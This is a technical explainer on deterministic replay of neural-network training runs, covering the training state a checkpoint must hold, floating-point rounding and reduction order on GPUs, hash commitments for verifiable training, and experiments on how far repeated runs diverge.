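# Deterministic replay of training runs as a substitute for storing every checkpoint

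## What a training run leaves behind and what a replay needs

A neural network learns in many small steps, each of which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Pretraining a language model takes tens of thousands of these steps or more. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the run at particular steps, mainly so that they can resume after a crash, and they keep only some of them. Deterministic replay recovers the run at a step in between by loading a stored checkpoint and executing the recorded steps again, up to the step of interest, with the same data in the same order, the same random seeds and the same code.

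Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could already write working exploit code at step 41,250, but the developer has kept only the checkpoints from steps 41,000 and 42,000. Tests on those two checkpoints show what the model could do before and after step 41,250, but not at that step. With replay, the auditor loads the checkpoint from step 41,000, runs 250 steps and tests the result. Running another 750 steps should then reproduce the stored checkpoint at step 42,000. If the result differs, something in the replay or the records is wrong. Whether the replay can reproduce that checkpoint exactly, how much computation it takes, and what a match or near match would prove are separate questions.

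### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of examples. The model makes predictions on the batch, and the program combines the prediction errors into a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows how quickly and in which direction the loss would change as each weight changes. The optimizer uses the gradient to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, describes the same cycle and adds a detail that matters for replay. The update also changes the optimizer's internal numbers, so every step has its own version of both the weights and those numbers.

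Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, a system for auditing training that a client has outsourced, write the step as a formula:

S(i) = T(S(i−1), x(i))

Here x(i) is the batch at step i, T is the training procedure, and S(i) is the full training state after step i. To get from step 41,000 to step 41,250, the auditor applies T 250 times, using batches x(41,001) to x(41,250) in order. Each application needs the output of the previous one, so the auditor cannot skip steps.

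The formula holds only if S contains everything that the next step depends on:

- the weights;
- the optimizer state, which for the widely used optimizer Adam means two running averages per weight and a step counter;
- the state of every random-number generator, which decides for instance which values dropout (a technique that blanks out random parts of the network during training) sets to zero;
- the position in the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far the weights move at each step;
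- the position in the data.

A file of weights alone is therefore not enough for an exact restart, and Adam shows why. For every weight it keeps m, a running average of recent gradients, and v, a running average of their squares. With common settings, a new gradient g changes them to

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

and the weight then moves by −η · m̂/√v̂. The learning rate is η, and the hats mark a correction for the start of training, when the averages have little history: at step t, m̂ = m/(1 − 0.9^t) and v̂ = v/(1 − 0.95^t). (Adam also has a tiny constant in the denominator, which makes no difference here.)

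If a weight has running averages m = 0.02 and v = 0.0025 at step 41,000 and the next gradient is −0.01, a restart from the full state gives m = 0.017 and v = 0.00238 and moves the weight by −0.35η. A restart from the weights alone sets both averages to zero and the step counter to one, so the same gradient moves the weight by +η, nearly three times as far and in the opposite direction. Restoring the counter but not the averages moves it by +0.45η. The averages build up again within about a hundred steps, but by then the weights differ from those in the original run, and every later gradient depends on them.

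If the data loader's position isn't saved, the loader restarts at the beginning of the corpus and supplies x(1) where the original run had x(41,001). If the schedule's position isn't saved, the learning rate drops back to its warm-up value. Xia and colleagues warn that such a run can depart from the original while its weights still look plausible. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which is about checkpoint engineering rather than auditing, also treats Adam's averages as indispensable for a restart, although they account for most of a checkpoint's size.

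*SOLAR* (2026) gives one of the fuller lists of state. It describes a controller that adjusts the learning rate during pretraining and returns the run to an earlier checkpoint when training goes wrong. The rollback restores everything on the list above, separately for each process where that applies, as well as the state of mixed-precision arithmetic, such as the scaling factor that keeps small gradients from vanishing in 16-bit numbers. *SOLAR* tests this by forcing the learning rate to eight times its proper value and then rolling back. The run then followed the reference trajectory to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ on identical data samples, which is ample for continuing training, but the paper does not claim that the two runs matched bit for bit.

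### Records beyond the checkpoint

A checkpoint supplies S(i−1). The replay still needs x(i) and T, and T covers far more than the training script. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that open AI models should meet the standard of reproducible software builds, and lists what jointly determines a model's weights, down to the compiler and the connections between machines. Together with what other replay systems record, the list comes to this:

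| Record | What happens in a replay without it |
|---|---|
| The exact training data | A similar corpus gives a similar model with different weights |
| The order of the data | The right corpus arrives in the wrong batches |
| Seeds, and the random-number algorithm | Dropout and shuffling come out differently |
| Configuration, including schedules for batch size and learning rate | The steps have the wrong size |
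| Code for training, data loading and tokenization, with its dependencies | T is a different procedure |
| Versions of framework, GPU libraries, compiler and driver | The same operation may round differently |
| GPU model and interconnect | The same operation may round differently |
| Parallelism layout (how the run splits model and data across GPUs) | Sums run in another order, and often the data does too |
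| Every manual intervention | The replay follows the plan where the run departed from it |

Data order can depend on the hardware. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues describe a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that they trained so that outsiders could replay it. They note that an ordinary data loader may give the same order every time on one cluster but a different order when the number of GPUs changes. They therefore defined the data as a single stream, fixed by the seed and the list of data files, before dividing it among GPUs. A small record is enough to store the position in the stream: how many documents the run has taken from each source, how many passes it has made, the state of the generator that mixes the sources, and any text left over from the last cut. Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning* (2022), store less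 but recompute more. Their tool, DETrain, reruns the training loop from the beginning but executes only the shuffling, which takes little compute, until it reaches the right place.

Saving the seed also doesn't guarantee an identical replay. Donaghy and colleagues note that the random numbers also depend on the type of chip. CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs each use their own generator, so one seed gives a different sequence on each of them. Even on one machine, parallel threads may share a generator, and the numbers each thread gets then depend on the order in which the threads draw them. Xu and colleagues trained an image classifier twice with the same global seed. In the worst case, accuracy under attack was 28% for one copy and 48% for the other, though both did about equally well on ordinary images. DETrain gives each training example its own generator and switches on the frameworks'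 deterministic settings. With these changes, all 29 programs in their evaluation produced identical weights when replayed from the beginning and from checkpoints, though the tests used a single GPU and models much smaller than today's.

Records of interventions are probably the easiest to lose. Open-1B ran in seven segments because of engineering problems, and it skipped ten of its 80,957 optimizer steps. The code dropped five steps whenever the gradient grew beyond a set size, so an exact replay repeats those skips automatically. If an engineer skips a bad batch by hand, a replay can repeat the skip only if someone logged it. The rollbacks in *SOLAR* are harder to replay because the learning-rate controller does not roll back with the rest of the run. It keeps the update that the failure triggered, so the second pass through the same steps can use different learning rates from the first.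 A replay therefore needs a record of the rollback and the controller's state.

### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

Even with all of this available, whether the replay gives the same bits depends on the machine. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often conflate. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same hardware, with the same software and configuration. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware. A run can repeat exactly on its own GPU and still differ from the same run on another model of GPU, because computers round nearly every result and different chips add up long sums in different orders.

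The "deterministic mode" of a machine-learning framework offers only the first property, determinism. Hatta reports that under the guidance for PyTorch, which many of these systems use, results are repeatable on a given platform and release but are not generally guaranteed to match across GPU designs or PyTorch versions. Determinism is enough for a developer who replays last month's run on the same cluster, but an auditor who has different GPUs or replays the run five years later needs either bitwise reproducible operations or a preserved copy of the old system.

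### Hash commitments

An auditor also needs some assurance that the records are the original ones, which usually comes from a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. If the developer hands over the fingerprint of some weights during training, the developer cannot later substitute other weights without detection.

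A developer can combine the fingerprints of many files in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Each node is the hash of the nodes below it, so the single hash at the root commits the developer to all the fingerprints. To show that one of 80,000 entries is in the tree, the developer reveals about 17 other hashes.

Per-step hashes make sparse checkpoints more useful. Open-1B's developers released a full checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so an auditor can regenerate a step between checkpoints and check it against its hash without needing its stored weights. The check works only if the replay is exact. If one replayed number is off in its last bit, the two hashes will be completely different, and the auditor cannot tell whether the error is trivial or large. Measuring how close the replay came requires the original weights or at least a coarser summary of them.

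*OVIG* (2026) requires the company that does the training to commit to the states at the ends of all intervals before it learns which intervals the checkers will replay, so it cannot repair the chosen ones afterwards. But a developer can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one, so Xia and colleagues rely on replay to check whether the record is true.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) already described most of the method of combining checkpoints, hashes and partial replay. It proposed storing occasional checkpoints, the indices of the data used between them and, where necessary, the random generator state, all under a signed hash tree. A verifier would then pick intervals and recompute them. The paper assumed that these records determine the result of training, and much of the later work addresses problems with that assumption.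 *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied the idea to rules on large training runs, with verifiers checking a "training transcript" of data, settings and weight snapshots. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) derived the data order from a hash of the dataset, so that the developer can't choose a convenient order, and accepted a retrained segment if its weights were close enough to the reported ones. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) returned to exact matching. The trainer logs how it rounded, and the auditor corrects its own rounding to agree, so that their hashes match. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer commits to a compact summary of the weights, optimizer state and batch at every step, and a few randomly chosen steps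 are replayed.

### What regenerated weights are for

Most of that work treats the regenerated weights as a means of checking the developer. They have two other uses, and the demands differ.

An auditor may want to run new tests on an earlier model, as in the example of step 41,250. Engineers already do something similar on a small scale with hindsight logging. After a run has finished, the engineer adds a logging statement to the program and replays just enough of it to get the output the statement would have produced originally. *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (2023) extends this technique to many versions of an experiment. An auditor could add a battery of capability tests in the same way. The regenerated model has to behave as the original did, and a close copy could conceivably be enough.

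Checking that the declared recipe produced the released weights is more demanding, because the developer may be hiding something, such as undeclared data. The auditor needs the regenerated weights only for the comparison and can delete them afterwards. A difference between the two sets of weights that would be harmless in a capability test is a problem here, because it could come from rounding or from something the developer hid.

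Replay can also help find the step at which a model's behavior changed. If a behavior is absent at step 41,000 and present at step 42,000, and persists once it appears, a binary search over regenerated checkpoints can find the step where it appeared in about ten tests. The data record then shows which batch the model saw at that step. Xu and colleagues tracked down a training fault in a similar way. The accuracy of an image classifier sometimes collapsed after about an hour of training. Of two ordinary runs with the same starting weights and seeds, one never showed the fault and the other showed it after 62,500 iterations. With DETrain's deterministic settings, the fault appeared at iteration 54,500 every time, so they could add code to inspect the surrounding steps. They found that the gradients had become very large, and removed the fault by lowering the learning rate before that point.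 They could not replay the earlier collapse at iteration 62,500, however, because that run had not used deterministic settings. Turning the settings on afterwards only let them study the fault in a new run.

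## Arithmetic reasons why one recipe can give different weights

The two ordinary runs of that image classifier started from the same weights and seeds, but only one collapsed. Such differences usually begin with rounding. A computer stores each value with a fixed number of digits and rounds nearly every result to fit, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from the left, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and then loses the second 0.004 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds up:

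(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

Addition on paper is associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference. Floating-point addition, which computers use for fractions, is not. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, a system for reproducible training with 4-bit numbers, write the computed sum as

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ)

where δ is a small relative error whose maximum depends on the number format. Its actual value depends on how far the exact sum lies from the nearest number that the format can hold, so a different order produces different partial sums and different errors. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven decimal digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps between two and three, so the example above is close to real conditions.

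Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of products, often thousands of them, and the gradient for one weight is a sum of contributions from every token in the batch. The order in which the machine adds the terms is called the reduction order.

### Orders that change from run to run

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a fast way to total their results is atomic addition, in which each thread adds its part to a shared total in memory as soon as it finishes. The hardware prevents additions from overwriting each other but doesn't fix their order. That order depends on conditions that don't repeat exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists several, including which threads are waiting for memory, what the cache holds, and the clock speed, which drops when the chip gets hot.

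In language-model training, the best-known case is the backward pass of attention. Attention relates tokens to one another by comparing a "query" from one token with "keys" from others, and the backward pass computes its gradients. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gradient for a query is a sum over all the keys, and that the usual kernel (the program that carries out one operation on a GPU) assigns different blocks of keys to different processors on the chip. Each processor then atomically adds its share to the query's gradient. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has a deterministic mode in which the processors wait and add their shares in a set order, but the waiting can cut throughput by up to 37.9%. Cankaya also points to atomic additions in some kernels that compute gradients for normalization layers.

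Fixing the seed does not remove these arithmetic differences. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes post-training runs that shared a base model and a seed, with no determinism setting turned on. In short tests, the losses of two such runs matched for two steps and diverged at the third. The seed fixed how the data was shuffled, but not the attention backward pass or the sums across GPUs.

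Matrix multiplication is less of a problem. According to Qiang and colleagues, its results can vary between runs only if the kernel divides the sum for a single output among several groups of threads, a technique called split-K. Split-K keeps a GPU busy when the matrices are small. The batches in language-model training are usually large enough to keep the GPU busy without it, so turning split-K off slows training only a little.

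Even if each kernel always adds in the same order, the software may not run the same kernel each time. An autotuner times several kernels for an operation and keeps the fastest. If two are almost equally fast, a slight delay can make it choose a different one the next time the program starts, and that kernel may add in a different order. Many libraries instead select kernels by rules based on the size of the matrices, the number format and the GPU model. Those rules give the same choice until one of these inputs or the library version changes.

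### Orders fixed by the layout and the chip

Much of what people call GPU randomness disappears when the setup stays the same. Cankaya ran trained language models repeatedly without any determinism settings and got identical bits as long as the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs did not change. Different cards of the same GPU model also agreed. The exceptions were a few models with weights compressed to integers, and Cankaya traced their variation to kernels that used atomic additions. Cankaya calls only these cases nondeterministic. The other differences come from computations that repeat exactly in a fixed setup but can give different results when the setup changes.

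This explains why a model may answer the same question differently even when it is set to always pick the most probable token, a problem that Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* discusses. The server processes each question in a batch with others, and a change in batch size can change the kernel and the reduction order. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other questions made a difference, but their content never did.

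Those experiments don't cover training, but Rhyner and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, and moved it from one GPU to four after step 40. Its losses matched those of an uninterrupted one-GPU run bit for bit through step 40, then began to differ at step 41. A control run that stopped and restarted at the same points but stayed on one GPU matched throughout, so saving and loading the checkpoint didn't cause the difference. An auditor who replays an interval on fewer GPUs than the developer used makes the same kind of change as the move from one GPU to four.

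Training on several GPUs usually uses data parallelism, in which each GPU processes part of the batch and the GPUs then add up their gradients. For example, one GPU that adds contributions of 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004 in turn, again rounding to three digits, gets 1.00. Two GPUs that add two contributions each get 1.00 and 0.008, which add up to 1.01. A single GPU can produce the same discrepancy if it splits its share of the batch into smaller portions, called micro-batches, to fit in memory, because changing the micro-batch size regroups the sum.

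Several other choices can also change the order in which numbers are added. The communication library may pass partial sums around the GPUs in a ring or combine them in a tree, depending on the amount of data, the number of GPUs and the network. It also sends gradients in bundles, and Rhyner and colleagues note that rebuilding the bundles for a new number of GPUs can change the order. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications among GPUs, and context parallelism splits long texts, so that the sums in attention run across several machines. Pipeline parallelism, by contrast, gives each GPU different layers and only passes results from one GPU to the next. Cankaya split a model this way over one, two and four GPUs and found no difference in its outputs.

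The number of GPUs can also change which examples are in a batch, as the developers of Open-1B found. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a data loader that keeps each global batch identical across GPU counts if the data recipe stays fixed. The loader controls only the data order, so other software has to control the order of the sums.

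Changing how training is split across machines can change the weights even if the arithmetic is exact. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Training code often limits how many tokens an expert may accept and penalizes uneven use of the experts, and it may apply either rule separately on each machine. With eight machines instead of four, the rule then applies to different groups of tokens. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, measured both this effect and the effect of rounding in models of 25 to 117 million parameters. After eight steps, switching on a per-machine rule had changed the predictions about 400 times as much as a layout change that affected only rounding, but by step 64 the two effects were the same size.

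The chip also determines part of the order of addition. NVIDIA GPUs multiply matrices in circuits called tensor cores, whose wiring fixes how each small group of products is added. On the A100, for BF16 numbers, the circuit adds eight products to a running total at a time, and other generations differ. Chips also use their own approximations for functions such as exponentials, so two GPU models can give different results even for an operation that involves no sum.

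### Random numbers

Each GPU in a large run usually has its own random-number generator, so changing the number of GPUs can change which values dropout zeroes, even if all the seeds stay the same. Suppose four GPUs split a batch of 32 examples evenly. Example 9 is the first on the second GPU and uses the first numbers from that GPU's generator. If eight GPUs split the same batch, example 9 is the first on the third GPU and uses that GPU's generator instead, so dropout zeroes different values for it.

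Tensor parallelism complicates this further, because the GPUs need identical random draws for the parts of the model that each holds in full and separate draws for the parts split between them. Megatron, NVIDIA's library for large training runs, therefore manages the random number generators itself. NVIDIA's *megatron datasets* warns that user code that resets the GPU seed while loading data can cause problems with model parallelism. A more robust method is to compute each draw from the seed, the step, the example's number and the position within the example, so that the draw doesn't depend on which GPU does the work. DETrain uses a similar idea, with a separate generator for each training example.

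Modern language models typically leave out dropout, as *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) notes, but training with 4-bit numbers can still require random draws after the data order is fixed. A 4-bit format has so few values that ordinary rounding would turn many small gradients into zero. NVIDIA's published recipe for its 4-bit format NVFP4 therefore uses stochastic rounding for gradients. This rounds a number three tenths of the way from one value to the next up with a probability of 30% and down otherwise. The rounding is correct on average, but an exact replay has to reproduce every random draw.

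### How a last-bit difference grows

If one weight differs in its last bit after step 1, the model makes slightly different predictions on the same batch at step 2. This slightly changes the gradients of many other weights, and the optimizer uses those gradients to compute the weights for step 3.

Adam, the optimizer introduced in the previous section, can enlarge a difference sharply because it divides each gradient average by the typical size of that weight's gradients. At the first step of training, m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so the update is

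−η · g/√(g²) = −η or +η

however small g is. Suppose three contributions to a gradient are 1.00, 0.004 and −1.00. In that order, three-digit arithmetic gives 0, and the weight stays where it is. If the machine adds 1.00 and −1.00 first, it gets 0.004, and Adam moves the weight by the full learning rate η. Plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, would have moved it by only 0.004η.

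Later in training, the running averages dampen the effect. With the settings used earlier, a difference d in one gradient shifts the update by roughly 0.1 · d/√v̂ times the learning rate η. For the example weight from the previous section, with gradients of around 0.05, a rounding difference of 10⁻⁶ shifts the update by about two millionths of η. If the weight's gradients were typically around 10⁻⁶, the same difference would shift it by about a tenth of η. The size of the rounding error relative to the weight's usual gradient therefore matters more than its absolute size.

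Routers in mixture-of-experts models amplify differences more abruptly, because a token either goes to an expert or doesn't. If two experts have almost the same score, a change in the last bit can swap them. The token then passes through a different subnetwork, and training on it updates different weights. Xin compared routing decisions between runs with different layouts. At step 16, the typical score gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out was 380 to 700 times smaller for decisions that had changed than for those that had not. Once enough decisions had changed, the weights themselves differed, and clear-cut decisions began to change too. Between steps 8 and 64, the KL divergence between the runs' predictions grew about five million times, from 4 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻². A comparable model without a router still showed no measurable difference at step 8. All of these runs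 used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so they show the router's contribution but can't separate out the optimizer's.

Dividing a model into more experts makes near-ties more common. At a fixed total model size, Xin counted 2.7% of routing decisions as near-ties with 8 experts and 23% with 64.

Rounding can also remove a difference. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* gives two examples of sums whose FP32 totals depend on the order of addition. For 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, rounding the totals to 16 bits makes them equal. For 10.02, 13.1628 (shortened here) and 0.2, the totals lie on either side of a rounding boundary, so the 16-bit results differ in their last bit.

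Neighboring BF16 values are 65,536 times as far apart as neighboring FP32 values of similar size. If two copies of a weight differ by one FP32 unit, rounding to BF16 will usually make them identical, but about once in 65,536 cases it will leave them one BF16 unit apart. In a model with a billion weights that all differed by one FP32 unit, about 15,000 would still differ after rounding, each by 65,536 times as much as before, so the average difference would be unchanged.

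Many training programs also keep a "master" copy of the weights in FP32 and make a lower-precision copy for each step's calculations. NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe does this too. Two runs can then have identical 16-bit weights but different master copies, until a later update pushes a weight in one master copy across a rounding boundary. A match between released 16-bit weights therefore doesn't prove that the full training states match. In Xin's experiments, runs of the model without a router drifted much further apart in 16-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic, so lower precision didn't make training more repeatable.

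### Fixing the order or making the sum exact

One remedy is to make the machine add in the same order every time. In vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to deterministic reinforcement learning with Megatron, the user removes FlashAttention-3, forbids nondeterministic kernels, makes the GPUs combine their sums in a ring, and fixes the working memory of the matrix library. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch has a general setting that replaces nondeterministic operations where it can and stops with an error where no replacement exists. These measures make a run repeatable on the same system, and several developers report doing this in production.

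To survive a change of layout, the order has to be defined for the whole sum before the software divides the work. For eight terms it might be

((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))

One GPU can do all of this, two can take half each, or four can take a pair each, and the rounding is the same as long as the GPUs combine their results in the prescribed order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) changes both the matrix multiplications and the sums between GPUs so that the number of GPUs sharing the model no longer affects the result. Such kernels can't be tuned to the hardware as freely. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication throughput for kernels whose order doesn't depend on batch size. A fixed order also doesn't guarantee the same result on chips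 that round differently.

The other remedy is to keep enough digits that no addition needs rounding, then round once at the end. In the three-digit example, a four-digit accumulator would hold 1.008 exactly and give 1.01 in any order. General methods of this kind are slow. Rhyner and colleagues cite one that can take up to 16 times as long as ordinary matrix multiplication.

CertiSum reduces the cost by exploiting how little a 4-bit number can hold. In the format it uses, MXFP4, blocks of 32 numbers share a scale, and each number is a whole multiple, from 0 to 12 and with either sign, of half that scale. A product of two such numbers is therefore a whole number no larger than 144 in the appropriate unit. If all the blocks had the same scale, a sum of 4,096 products could reach at most 589,824, while FP32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The sum would be exact in any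 order. Blocks with larger scales count for more and can push the total past that limit, so CertiSum checks whether

Σ|aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

where aₖ and bₖ are the whole numbers being multiplied. It accepts the ordinary fast result if the condition holds and recomputes the sum exactly if it can't confirm that. In one 200-step test on web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication outputs. The checks and exact calculations added between 12% and 61% to the time for a training step with larger inputs, compared with a similar 4-bit system that allowed rounding errors.

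An exact sum gives the same answer only if every layout adds the same terms. If each GPU formed its own blocks of 32 numbers, dividing the model differently would change the shared scales and therefore the 4-bit values. CertiSum avoids this by assigning numbers to blocks according to their position in the whole matrix. The per-machine rules in mixture-of-experts models raise the same problem, so either the software has to apply them to the whole batch or the replay has to use the original division into machines.

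## Experiments on how far repeated runs diverge

Rounding can separate two runs of the same recipe, but how far apart they end up depends partly on what an auditor compares. Suppose the original run had weights θ at some step and the replay arrives at θ′. The most direct comparison is the distance between the weights, usually calculated as

‖θ − θ′‖ = √Σ(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)²

which is zero only if every weight matches. An auditor can also compare aggregate scores, such as loss or accuracy on a benchmark, or count the individual questions on which the two models disagree.

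Aggregate scores can hide a lot of disagreement. Two models that each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly can disagree on 600 of them, if each misses 300 that the other gets right. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports that different settings produced identical dataset scores but different answers to the same inputs in diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. The paper calculates a flip rate for each question, which is the share of settings whose answer differs from the most common one. If seven out of ten settings agree, the flip rate is 30%. The settings changed how a finished model runs, not how it was trained, but the same calculation would work for ten training runs.

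### From one gradient to 200 steps

Qiang and colleagues measured the noise in a single operation, the backward pass of attention. They ran it ten times on identical 16-bit inputs and recorded the largest difference between any entry of the gradient and its value in a reference pass. This difference averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every token could attend to every other and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when tokens could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, but it was zero with a deterministic kernel.

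They say that such deviations can accumulate, but their test included no training steps and used random inputs. They also report the deviations only in absolute terms, whereas the effect on an Adam update depends on how large the deviation is relative to the weight's usual gradients.

Rhyner and colleagues split a whole model, Qwen3-8B-Base, across four GPUs instead of two and counted how many of its next-token predictions changed. About 18 times as many changed in the 4-bit format MXFP4 as in 16-bit BF16. Repeating the run on two GPUs gave identical bits in both formats, so the change of layout accounts for the whole difference. They counted the changes before training began, when the stored weights were still the same, so the result shows how sensitive the predictions are to rounding but does not measure how far training would separate the weights.

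They also trained the model for 200 steps from identical starting states, with the same batches in the same order. In one experiment, they compared an AMD GPU with an NVIDIA GPU, using a single sequence of 4,096 tokens per step. The other was the run that moved from one GPU to four after step 40 and changed layout again every 40 steps. It used AMD GPUs and four sequences per step. The table gives the differences in training loss for ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, without their method for making the sums exact.

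| Comparison | Web text | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| AMD and NVIDIA, median difference | 0.75% | 1.19% |
| AMD and NVIDIA, largest difference | 13.34% | 20.10% |
| Changing layout and fixed layout, largest difference | 4.2% | 3.0% |

A 13% difference on one sequence doesn't mean one model is 13% worse overall, and the medians suggest such differences were rare. The losses on the two makes of GPU differed at the first step, before any update to the weights. Each machine calculates the loss with its own arithmetic, so these figures include differences in measurement as well as differences between the weights. An auditor could separate the two by testing both sets of weights on the same machine. Rhyner and colleagues report only losses for these runs, so the distance between the weights is unknown.

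### Similar scores, different answers

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* gives the clearest example of runs on different types of GPU producing models with similar overall performance but very different predictions. Its experiments trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, for 100 passes through its data, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. The runs used three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of GPU repeated exactly, but between types, the weights moved further apart as training went on.

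The paper also compares this divergence with the effect of changing the data order, averaging over ten pairs of models. Changing the GPU model left the weights 1.1 apart and the outputs 0.26 apart, while changing the data order left the weights 133.2 apart and the outputs 5.3 apart. The hardware effect was about 120 times smaller than the data-order effect when measured by weights, but only about 20 times smaller when measured by outputs. An auditor who looked only at the weights would underestimate how much the hardware changed the model's behavior relative to data order.

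Earlier research had found that training could diverge even on the same hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a study that repeatedly trained one convolutional network under identical settings. The learned weights and the outputs differed substantially between runs, especially with nondeterministic GPU operations. Higher-precision arithmetic reduced the variation but did not remove it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares two 150-million-parameter pretraining runs with the same starting weights and data order. They differed from each other about as much as one of them differed from the published run it was meant to reproduce.

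Runs with different seeds give a sense of how large divergence can become. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs of 143,000 steps at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the initial weights and the way the text was packed into batches, so these runs differed by much more than rounding. Even so, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent among models of the same size. The only two outliers among the fifty runs were 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked during training.

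The individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Between seeds, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If the questions have four options and the models choose each option equally often, c is 0.25 and a κ of 0.5 corresponds to a p of 0.625, so the models give different answers to 37.5% of the questions, although their accuracy is nearly the same.

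These figures can't be used to estimate how far replayed runs diverge, because replay keeps the starting state and the data fixed. They do show that runs with similar benchmark scores can disagree a great deal.

Counting disagreements also requires a fixed test setup, because identical weights can give different answers in different setups. Rhyner and colleagues put 32 general-knowledge questions to a finished Qwen model, which always chose the most probable next token, for 64 tokens. In BF16 with deterministic settings, processing the questions in batches of four instead of one at a time changed 3 of the 32 answers. Also splitting the model across four GPUs raised the number to 7. In ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, batching changed 1 answer, and batching and splitting together changed all 32. An answer counted as changed if any of its tokens differed, which is a strict test, since one different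 token can alter everything after it. An auditor who tested the original weights on one GPU and the replayed weights on four could therefore find many disagreements even if the replay had been perfect.

### Early and late in training

A replay may begin near the start of training or close to the end. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how much the stage of training matters. They made training deterministic so that ordinary numerical noise couldn't interfere, then introduced a disturbance of known size:

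1. Train a network to step t.
2. Make a copy and change some of its weights slightly.
3. Train both networks to the end on the same batches, with the same random choices.
4. Compare the results.

Besides weight distance, they measured the loss barrier. To find it, they blended the two sets of weights in different proportions and checked whether the blends performed worse than the originals. If ℓ is the loss on the training data, the barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

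ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and an equal blend of their weights has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.4. A large barrier means that the networks have reached different solutions, while one near zero means that they lie in the same low-loss region, or basin.

In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training caused a large barrier at the end. The same disturbances had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, around 10% of the scale of the initial weights, caused a barrier. Networks can differ merely in the order of their neurons, but rearranging the neurons to match did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions.

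The experiment builds on 2020 work by Frankle and colleagues, who trained pairs of copies of a network with different batch orders from a chosen step onward. Copies that split after an unstable early period ended in the same loss basin. Changing the batch order is a much larger disturbance than rounding, so their results couldn't show how small a difference can separate two runs.

If the proportions from ResNet-20 held for Open-1B, the most sensitive period would be roughly its first 400 steps, but it is uncertain whether they hold for a language model. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20 mainly with plain gradient descent. They found that Adam and weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, both made training less stable, and language models are usually trained with both. A longer warm-up, larger batches and a wider, shallower network improved stability, but training was still sensitive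 at the start even when they combined a longer warm-up with the wider network.

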